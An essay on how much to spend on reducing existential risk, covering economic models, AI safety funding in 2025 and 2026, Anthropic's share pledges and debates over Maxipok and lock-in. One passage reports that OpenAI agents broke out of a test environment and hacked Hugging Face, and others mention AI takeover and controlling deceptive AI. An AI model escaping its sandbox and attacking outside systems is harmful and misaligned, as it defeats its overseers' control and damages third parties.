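In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everybody after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33% of them it was zero, because the risk was small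 or spending reduced it too little. These figures exclude future generations. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best budget in the main case rises to 29.5% of GDP.

These budgets look too high even by Jones's own valuation. After ten years, the average person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption in the model. Removing the avoidable half of the risk is therefore worth 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP, or 6% of GDP a year for ten years. Nobody should pay more than that, but the model's optimal budget is 15.8% a year. Over the decade, people would give up 1.6 years of GDP for a reduction in risk worth 0.4 years. The equation appears to include only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. If all ten years are included, the first dollar returns only about 40 cents in the main case, and the best budget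 is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their results are probably also too high.

Other reasonable inputs still support large budgets, so the correction does not defeat the general argument. If the risk is 5%, a typical answer in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the corrected equation gives a best budget of about 8% of GDP a year. How much the money reduces the risk matters just as much. Jones's main case implies that the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 9 million, whereas Greaves and MacAskill assume 1 in 100,000. If their figure is right, the best budget is roughly 0.5% of GDP a year even at a 1% risk.

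In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was at least 1% of US GDP, or over $310 billion a year. He also said he could not give an exact number, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", which is a much safer claim than the 1% figure.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get even larger numbers by estimating the value of removing the risk altogether. They imagine a planner who acts for everybody, discounts the future at 3% a year and expects an AI-run economy to grow by 30% a year. This planner would give up 87.5% of humanity's consumption every year for ever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Avoiding a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later would be worth about 25% of consumption, and at least 10% under any of the discount and growth rates they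 try.

Much of this comes from the assumed growth. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, people whose consumption was cut to an eighth would regain their original level in about seven years and then keep getting richer. The planner is giving up part of the enormous wealth that future growth would create.

The results also depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for 30% growth. If the value falls somewhat faster, at a rate Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance and would pay almost everything to remove the risk.

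They conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but they do not estimate how much safety another $1 billion would buy. Even a planner willing to give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a risk should pay nothing for research that does not reduce it.

### Why governments may spend less

Countries may not spend more even if doing so would benefit everyone, because safety is a global public good. A country that prevents a pandemic or an AI catastrophe protects all the others, whether or not they helped to pay. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their $400 billion programme would be worth about $65 billion to a country of 33 million people, a tenth of the United States' population, with the same wealth per person. Such a country would not pay for the programme alone. Seven of them would gain more than the cost if they shared it, but each would gain most if the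 other six paid. Shulman and Thornley point out that cooperation could also justify more expensive projects. A $1 trillion project that reduced risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

The same problem affects people and companies. A person who campaigns for safety bears much of the burden but receives a tiny part of the benefit, and politicians gain little from preventing disasters that voters rarely think about. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down. He suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that run most AI, to pay for safety research.

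Future people have the most to gain, but they cannot pay. If 10¹⁴ future people could each send back one cent, they would raise $1 trillion. They would have good reason to pay for refuges, for example. A well-stocked refuge would save very few of today's population, but the survivors might rebuild civilisation. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify almost no spending on refuges unless it also counted what citizens would pay for moral reasons, as Shulman and Thornley think it should. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on such projects.

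Fear of extinction might even weaken people's reasons to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) starts from the fact that people value later benefits less partly because they may not live to enjoy them. Having children offsets some of this, since the children may benefit even if their parents die early, but extinction would kill the children too. In the model, a family of constant size discounts the future at a rate equal to the annual risk of extinction. If that risk rises from 0.1% to 1%, the family values a benefit fifty years away at 61% of its full worth instead of 95%. A safety project that takes decades to produce benefits therefore becomes less attractive as the risk grows.

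However, higher risk also means there is more to prevent. In Thorstad's model of constant risk, the two effects cancel out when a programme removes a given proportion of this century's risk. The paradox is therefore strongest for slow projects and for those that remove a fixed amount of risk. It is also purely theoretical so far, since Growiec and Prettner offer no evidence that people who worry more about extinction invest less in the future.

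Neglect of this kind is encouraging for a donor, but it could end quickly. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost $40 billion a year. If that were all new money in a field that had been receiving $1 billion a year, funding would grow about 40-fold. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then do about one-fortieth as much good, so a 40-fold advantage over other causes would disappear.

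### Does this ask too much of people today?

A budget of 71% of world output seems like a reason to doubt the theory behind it. Greaves and Tarsney describe what such a world might be like. Most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism. A few grow enough rice and beans to keep the others alive, and there is little money for health care and none for art or games.

They think this world is unlikely to be the best one, even for somebody who cares only about the far future, because real people would burn out or rebel. Good projects that directly reduce existential risk might also run out once spending on them reaches a small share of output. After that, the most useful spending could be on good government, education and a prosperous economy, which people alive today want anyway.

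In their model, the sacrifice would also fall very unevenly. If everyone had $3,570 a year, a person now living on $500 would have about seven times as much, while the average American, who consumes about $56,000 a year, would lose 94% of it. The model assumes that output would stay the same after such a change, which is hard to believe.

Greaves and Tarsney's main reply is that an outcome can be best without anyone being obliged to bring it about. Many people accept that giving 99% of their income to the very poor would do more good than keeping it, but deny that they have a duty to give that much. If the demands of longtermism seem excessive, Greaves and Tarsney would give up the principle that we must always do the most good, rather than the estimate of how much good the spending would do. The estimate would still matter, because if the best budget is very large, it is much more plausible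 that we should move some way towards it than that we should do nothing.

Greaves and MacAskill go further, arguing that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and nobody has to break a serious moral rule. Even if there is an absolute limit on how much people can be morally required to sacrifice, they think rich societies are nowhere near it. Their argument is convincing for small budgets. Spending 0.25% of world output would cost about $31 per person a year, and a donor who moves an existing gift from one cause to another gives up nothing extra. The argument is much less convincing for spending 20% or 71%, because the sacrifice is no longer small.

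The political problem would arise long before that. Shulman and Thornley expect that a government which put the far future first would lose the support of most of its citizens, because it would have to cut pensions and medical care, raise taxes, and perhaps build sealed underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They therefore want longtermists to commit to asking governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens freely choose to pay for future generations. They want this partly out of respect for other people's preferences, and partly because voters who fear longtermists would go too far may not trust them with even the modest programme that would benefit everyone.

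## How well funded existential risk reduction was in late 2026

Around 2020, the only major foundation with a focus on advanced AI was spending less than $30 million a year on it. In 2026 one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, expected to commit more than 30 times as much. Greaves and MacAskill made their estimate for AI safety in the earlier period, so its advantage over malaria nets is now smaller than they found. How much smaller depends on which money is counted, because reports of new AI wealth can refer to spending on existential risk, charitable spending in general, pledges, or what companies spend on making their own products safe.

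### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and strengthening organisations). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million partway through 2026. On these figures, AI received five to seven times as much as biosecurity in each of the three years.

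Organisations are probably spending much less in 2026 than funders are committing, because a commitment can pay for several years of work. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive people, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

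*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists 11 funders, including Coefficient Giving. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three quarters to just over half, mainly because of Longview Philanthropy ($350 million), which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million). These figures are best guesses. The Longview figure, for example, is twice the amount by which a total on its website rose in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another.

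The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI, and most of its giving is unrelated to existential risk. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of AI. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants, which cover engineered pandemics and human control of AI, but also cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million for 208 community groups.

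Coefficient Giving's total also includes other causes. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at over $1 billion. For 2026, TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a figure of $2 billion from Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, with about half going to charities that GiveWell recommends. Berger's figure must be rough, because $1 billion for those charities, over $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity already add up to more than $2 billion.

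Governments pay for most of the work on some other risks. The US government was due to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, far more than any donor spends on biosecurity, though much of that money guards against ordinary outbreaks. Newberry estimated that asteroid detection had cost $600 million in total up to about 2019, a third of what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026 alone. Philanthropy for preventing nuclear war is much smaller. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* mentions a $10 million consortium that Longview helped to launch in 2025 to revive the field. Berger said that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy can act on AI while regulators get ready.

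Company spending on safety is the hardest to count. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but some of that work also makes products more reliable, and companies would pay for it even if they weren't concerned about extinction. Companies share only a small part of their safety spending with outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports just over $5 million for 11 organisations from a fund run by an industry body. If companies spent another $1 billion a year on research that lowers existential risk, the total would rise from $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion. With logarithmic returns, the next donated dollar would then do about a third less good than one would estimate from the philanthropic figures.

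Pledges are much larger than any of these sums. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 share offering price.

| Kind of money | Where it comes from | Date | Amount | What the figure counts |
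|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Only major foundation focused on advanced AI | About 2020 | Under $30 million a year | Work on advanced AI |
| Existential risk | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Commitments to AI safety and security |
| Existential risk | Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, expected for the full year |
| Existential risk | Coefficient Giving | 2026, part of year | Over $150 million | Biosecurity grants |
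| Existential risk | Eleven AI safety funders | 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Sum of best guesses, with some double counting |
| Existential risk | Longview and partners | 2025 | $10 million | A consortium on nuclear risk |
| Existential risk | Asteroid programmes | Total to about 2019 | $600 million | Detection |
| Partly existential risk | OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | Over $130 million | AI resilience grants close to approval |
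| Partly existential risk | US government | 2017 | Almost $13 billion | All health security |
| Charity generally | Coefficient Giving | 2026 | About $2 billion | All causes |
| Charity generally | OpenAI Foundation | Year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | All its programmes |
| Pledge | OpenAI Foundation | No end date | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
| Pledge | Anthropic's founders | November 2026 | $112 billion | 80% of their shares, for any cause |
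| Company safety | Frontier Model Forum's fund | One round of grants | Over $5 million | Research outside the companies |

### What Anthropic's share offering might add

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026. Three separate promises now depend on the price of those shares.

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares between them, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Anthropic's filing for the offering describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders could change their minds. They have not decided when they will give or to whom.

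Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund can give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI (Olson 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Anthropic may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, this would first happen at about $124.50 a share.

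The third promise comes from Anthropic's employees, about half of whom have joined a donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for every share pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion.

The share price was volatile, closing at $97.17 on the first day of trading and $87.64 on the third. Fortune reported that by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120. The table values the same shares at different prices.

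| Share price | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund | Employees' pledges and company matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $59 (last private funding round) | $79 billion | $50 billion | $47 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $112 billion | $70 billion | $66 billion |
| $88 (23 November) | $119 billion | $74 billion | $70 billion |
| $120 (4 December) | $162 billion | $102 billion | $96 billion |

Little of this can reach charities yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Charities may have to wait even longer if donors put their shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction but has no deadline for passing the money on.

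Much of it will also go to causes other than existential risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the founders' pledge as a response to the concentration of wealth. The company's recent gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area and $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. But some of the people involved have long been interested in doing the most good per dollar. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, discussed how to find the best charitable causes when they were doctoral students. Donors who think that way may choose AI safety or malaria nets.

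In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, according to TNW. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, roughly 20 times what the bulletin's funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, funding would about triple, to $5.5 billion a year.

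### Why extra money may be slow to help

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving called efforts to reduce risks from AI "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. Less than a year later, it said that limited staff time was the main thing preventing it from doing more.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually waits another year. At those rates, giving away an extra $10 billion a year would take between 100 and 330 more grantmakers. The funders in the bulletin employ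 about 110 people in total on AI safety.

A commenter on the post doubted that a shortage of staff was the obstacle. He named five established organisations that could use an extra $10 million, and pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), hires temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The post's author would not discuss particular groups, but gave general reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving thinks well of might still be short of money. It might be seeking other donors to avoid relying on one, be unable to use more money well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, or be waiting for a review. He also said that his team would spend much of its time creating new organisations, which takes longer than responding to applications.

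Both are partly right. Funders can expand organisations they know quite quickly, and Coefficient Giving committed as much in August 2026 as in all of 2025. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. It now usually requires only one person besides the main investigator to sign off on a grant. Most of the grants above $20 million that its catastrophic risk teams have ever made date from 2026. But returns are likely to diminish first on large grants to familiar groups, and faster decisions leave less time to notice that a project might do harm.

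New organisations are harder to fund because somebody has to start them. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that most potentially helpful activities have no significant project working on them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI models from theft.

Recruiting people takes time as well. In a May 2026 post, Coefficient Giving extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, and said that its hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned. The author wrote that graduates with little experience had done well as grantmakers, but that the organisation needs more managers before it can take on many of them. Research groups also struggle to hire. Coefficient Giving encourages them to ask for higher salaries and more computing power. Higher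 pay may attract a researcher who would otherwise build more capable AI, but if two safety groups bid for the same person, the field pays more for the same work. Extra money therefore achieves less when there are too few skilled people to use it.

### Work that the money misses

Research has been easier to fund than politics. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous research on aligning AI. That is four times what Anthropic gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, written when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, notes that foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns and that some think tanks outside the United States avoid Coefficient Giving's money because they don't want to appear to be under American influence.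 Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will not fill the gap in political funding, because the company has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving.

The neglect of campaigning is promising because it comes from legal limits and worries about reputation, which are unrelated to whether campaigning works. Individuals can give to campaigns that foundations could not support. The small amount of money in nuclear security is a weaker reason to give, because Open Philanthropy left that field out after judging the work less cost-effective on average than AI safety.

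Work that reaches politicians can also lack basic support. Founders Pledge says that when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of AI safety organisations each prepared their own response, duplicating effort and contradicting one another in public. Founders Pledge recommended $100,000 to help the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, improve its communications.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* says little of the new wealth is likely to reach PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which want to stop or slow AI companies, because donors may avoid criticising the industry that made them rich. Other donors support such work. Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities, but the bulletin forecasts that SFF will give only about $30 million in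 2026.

### Paying the people who check AI companies

The new money could also weaken the independence of evaluators, the organisations that test AI models and check companies' safety claims. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company.

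Practice varies. METR, which evaluates advanced models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI have no published policy on gifts from employees of those companies. (Transformer has an interest of its own, which it discloses: Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

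A ban on direct gifts may not be enough. Coefficient Giving now invites other wealthy donors to contribute to its funds, so an evaluator that refuses a gift from an Anthropic employee could still receive the same money as a grant. The employee would have less control over who receives the money, but the evaluator would still depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

Some important checks on AI companies already rely on philanthropy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, helped METR investigate. That grant came mostly from a Facebook fortune, but future grants may come from AI shares. TNW points out that funding for scrutiny would then shrink if AI valuations fell, just as the case for scrutiny became stronger. Whether the case would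 become stronger depends on why valuations fell. If AI had stopped improving, there might be less to fear. But if investors had lost patience with companies still racing to build more powerful systems, those companies might cut their own safety work just as outside evaluators ran out of money.

### Which leads survive the new funding

With logarithmic returns, if a dollar for AI safety starts out doing 10 times as much good as a dollar for nets, that advantage disappears once AI safety funding has grown tenfold. The table shows how many times as much good the next dollar for AI safety would do as a dollar for nets, assuming the advantages estimated in earlier sections held when funding was $30 million a year.

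| Assumption | $30 million a year | Ten times as much | 100 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ expected future lives | 40 trillion | 4 trillion | 400 billion | 40 billion |
| 10¹⁴ expected future lives | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| 10¹⁴ lives, with AI a tenth as dangerous | 400 | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 20% extinction risk in every century, half of it from AI | 200 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
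| 1% chance that the danger passes and leaves 10¹⁴ lives | 40 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 20% risk in every century, with Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The $1.8 billion expected in 2026 is 60 times the starting figure of $30 million, which falls between the tenfold and hundredfold columns. Growth of that size would reduce a lead of 4,000 to about 70 and eliminate a lead of 40. The field's true growth is smaller, because the $30 million was one foundation's spending and the $1.8 billion is the spending of eleven funders.

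The rule also overstates the fall for another reason. Greaves and MacAskill estimated the average effect of a $1 billion programme, which was already far larger than existing budgets, so their estimate includes some diminishing returns. Suppose that the field had spent $200 million in total when they wrote and has spent $3 billion by now. With returns that depend on total spending, the average value of each million dollars in their programme was

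*k × ln(1,200/200) / 1,000 = k/558*

and the next million today is worth *k*/3,000, nearly a fifth as much. On these assumptions, the lead of 4,000 has fallen only to about 740, and the lead of 40 to about seven. The totals are only illustrative, but they suggest that the tenfold column is a better guide to late 2026 than the hundredfold one.

Another tenfold rise would take AI safety funding to $18 billion a year. That would require more than 40% of the $37 billion in Ransohoff's projection, and would leave a lead of between about seven and 74 for somebody who expects 10¹⁴ future lives. A hundredfold rise from the 2026 level would take funding to $180 billion a year, nearly five times the whole projection, and would reduce that lead to between 0.7 and seven. For somebody who expects 10²⁴ lives, the lead would still be in the billions.

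New money is also going to the benchmark. The same donors may spend billions on malaria and other diseases, as Coefficient Giving did in 2026, which could use up the cheapest ways of saving lives. If the cost of saving a life with nets doubled, every lead in the table would double.

### Money that has not arrived yet

The value of a donation depends on expected funding as well as current funding. If results last and what matters is the total work done before a dangerous AI exists, a gift today adds to the same total as every other gift made before then. Suppose that the field has spent $3 billion so far and will receive another $30 billion in time. The value of the last dollar is then *k*/33 billion instead of *k*/3 billion. Unless giving early has some advantage, a dollar given today has the same value as that last one, which is an eleventh of what past spending alone would suggest.

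Uncertainty about the new money weakens this conclusion. If there is an even chance that all $30 billion arrives or none of it does, a dollar donated today is worth, on average, 55% of what it would be worth without any new money. Treating the average of $15 billion as certain would give only 17%. The first figure is higher because it includes the possibility that no new money arrives, which is when a donation matters most.

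Donors have good reasons to give early. Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Transformer reports a similar argument by Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases and said he would probably take the expected surge into account in his own donations. Suppose a charity can triple its budget each year without losing quality, and new donors will offer it more than it can use next year. If it has $2 million this year, it can use $6 million next year. An extra $500,000 now would let it use $7.5 million next year, which is $1.5 million more useful work.

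Early money can also make later money more effective, and even a small improvement matters when the later sum is large. If a $10 million programme to train grantmakers to choose better projects made a later $10 billion 0.1% more effective, it would do as much good as adding $10 million to that sum. A 1% improvement would do ten times as much good. Nobody has measured such effects.

Charities that expand before expected donations arrive take a risk. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, promised grants to many nonprofits shortly before the exchange collapsed in 2022. Some had relied on that money, and others had to return grants. Anthropic earns real revenue, so Kaufman does not expect anyone to have to return its employees' donations, but a fall in the share price before spring 2027 could still leave charities with more staff than they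 can pay. Early donors can reduce this risk by funding reserves as well as new staff.

The case for hurrying is weaker for work that the new donors are unlikely to support. If a group that campaigns against AI companies will be as short of money in 2028 as it is now, a gift in 2028 will face little more competition than one made today, so a donor loses less by waiting to see which projects succeed. But waiting only makes sense if the work will still have time to help. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, a new organisation funded by a founder's gift that becomes possible in November 2027 would have only months to hire people and produce anything useful.

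## Choosing among ways to improve the long-term future

A donor who cares about the distant future could reduce existential risk, which makes that future more likely, or try to make it better, for example by working on the laws or values that a surviving civilisation will have. Both kinds of work affect the same vast future, so its size largely cancels out when comparing them, as it does when comparing two existential risks. How much funding each already receives can then determine which is the better choice.

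The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised a problem for Bostrom's argument in 2013: if the future is enormous, shaping it is overwhelmingly important, but preventing catastrophes may not be the best way to do so. What people do today could also change norms, political systems and values in ways that persist. *Past and Future Trajectory Changes* calls lasting improvements of this kind "trajectory changes". Beckstead thought they gave some support to broad work, such as improving education and government, because nobody can predict which small changes will last.

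### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi put the point into a formula. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone wastes the same time or money. The action is worth

*(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)*

As in the formula for value per dollar, *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is how good the future would be on average if we avoid one, *x* marks the action, and *b* marks the baseline.

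The first term is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by making an existential catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by making the future better if no such catastrophe occurs. The formula assigns zero value to a future after an existential catastrophe.

Reducing existential risk can conflict with improving the trajectory of a surviving civilisation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that terrorists will make a disease that kills everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If a surviving future is otherwise worth 100 units, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 unit and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5 units. The world government therefore causes a net loss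 of four units, or about 4%. Somebody following Maxipok would still support it, because it makes existential catastrophe less likely.

If the terrorists posed a 10% risk, the government would be worth having, because the expected value would be 95 units with it and 90 without it. The example proves that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but it doesn't prove that this happens often.

### Are futures either near-worthless or near-best?

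Following Maxipok would rarely be a mistake if middling futures were almost impossible. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy. It holds that, whatever we do, nearly every possible future has a value close either to zero or to some very high level. We could then do much good only by making the high-value futures more likely. Bostrom similarly wrote, in his reply to Beckstead, that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

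One defence of Dichotomy is that civilisations converge on good values. Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time, so one good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who ruled the world, for example, might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

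Great wealth might lead people to pursue moral aims even where argument does not. People soon run out of useful ways to spend money on themselves, so the very rich citizens of a future civilisation might spend nearly everything on moral aims, even if they cared about them only a little. But some selfish desires are never satisfied, as when many people each want to be the richest. Moral aims can also be mistaken, and MacAskill and Assadi give the example of people building endless temples to a favourite god. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the paper's summary on the EA Forum, replies that people who want to do whatever is truly right should come to agree as they share what they know. That is plausible for such people, but the commenter accepts that somebody devoted to chickens and somebody devoted to cows could share all their information and still disagree.

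Dichotomy might also be true because goodness has an upper limit. In one possible future, a hundred billion people at a time are free and wonderfully happy on an unspoiled Earth. MacAskill and Assadi would not give this up for a 0.1% chance of something better, however good, and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If this future is close to the limit, many other surviving futures may be too. But the limit would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to approach it and high enough that the present world is not already close to it.

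Badness, on the other hand, seems to have no limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If the happy world is nearly as good as possible, even a 1 in 10²² chance that somebody fills all those systems with suffering would make survival bad on average. This defence of Maxipok could therefore undermine the case for survival.

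A further defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than any other likely use. If one kind of mind got a thousand times as much happiness from a unit of energy as anything else people might build, other futures would be worth almost nothing compared with one full of such minds. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next. But the felt intensity of light or sound grows roughly with the logarithm of its physical strength, which suggests that extremes are rarer.

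MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that people would swap ten certain years as good as their best experiences for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible. Anyone who thought the best possible experience was more than a thousand times better should take the gamble. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, because humans did not evolve to be happy and other beings might be capable of much more happiness.

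Even if one use of resources is far better than the rest, the resources may be divided among groups that choose different uses. If 30% of the galaxies go to groups that choose the best use and the rest go to groups that choose something nearly worthless, the future has about 30% of its possible value. Slightly raising the share that goes to the best use would improve the future even if it prevented no catastrophe.

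The commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that a very fine division could restore Dichotomy. If a thousand groups each had an independent 30% chance of choosing the best use, the total would usually be between 27% and 33%, so all surviving futures would be about equally good. But the groups would probably not be independent, because shared laws or AI systems could influence all of them. Raising each group's chance from 30% to 31% would make the future about 3% better.

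Uncertainty also weakens Dichotomy. Someone who is 90% confident in it should still give an improvement to middling futures about a tenth of the value it would have if Dichotomy were false, unless the stakes are much higher if Dichotomy is true. The strict premise has to rule out nearly all middling futures, and none of the arguments for it comes close to doing that.

### What could last besides extinction

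Maxipok might still be right if catastrophes have permanent effects and the effects of everything else fade.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that this would not justify the usual work on existential risk. An AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation, so to think that outcome would be bad for the far future, we have to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. If we can make that judgement, it is unclear why we could never judge between two human civilisations with different governments.

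If humans went extinct, another civilisation might take our place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if most other mammals survived, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If each chance is 50% and they are independent, there is a 25% chance that nobody would replace us. Preventing human extinction would then be worth 75% less than if nobody could replace us, provided that the replacements would be as good as us on average. These probabilities are guesses, but the value of survival also depends on how good our civilisation would be compared with any that replaced it.

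Advanced AI could make other outcomes permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, could preserve a set of values for at least millions of years. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a dominant government might do this:

1. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and makes enforcing it the AI's goal.
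2. It gives the AI the power to enforce the constitution, for example through police and military robots.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goal.

The last step would be like bringing back the framers of the US Constitution to settle disputes about its meaning. Rulers might also stop ageing or design successors who share their values, which would remove two of the main reasons regimes have changed in the past. A short period of power could be enough to start the process. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and so on until the technology for permanent control arrives.

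This could also happen through space settlement. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that first settle the stars could hold them indefinitely and preserve their own values and forms of government.

MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. Lock-in means entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely to leave. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Nobody has observed anything like this, so both estimates rest on arguments about future technology.

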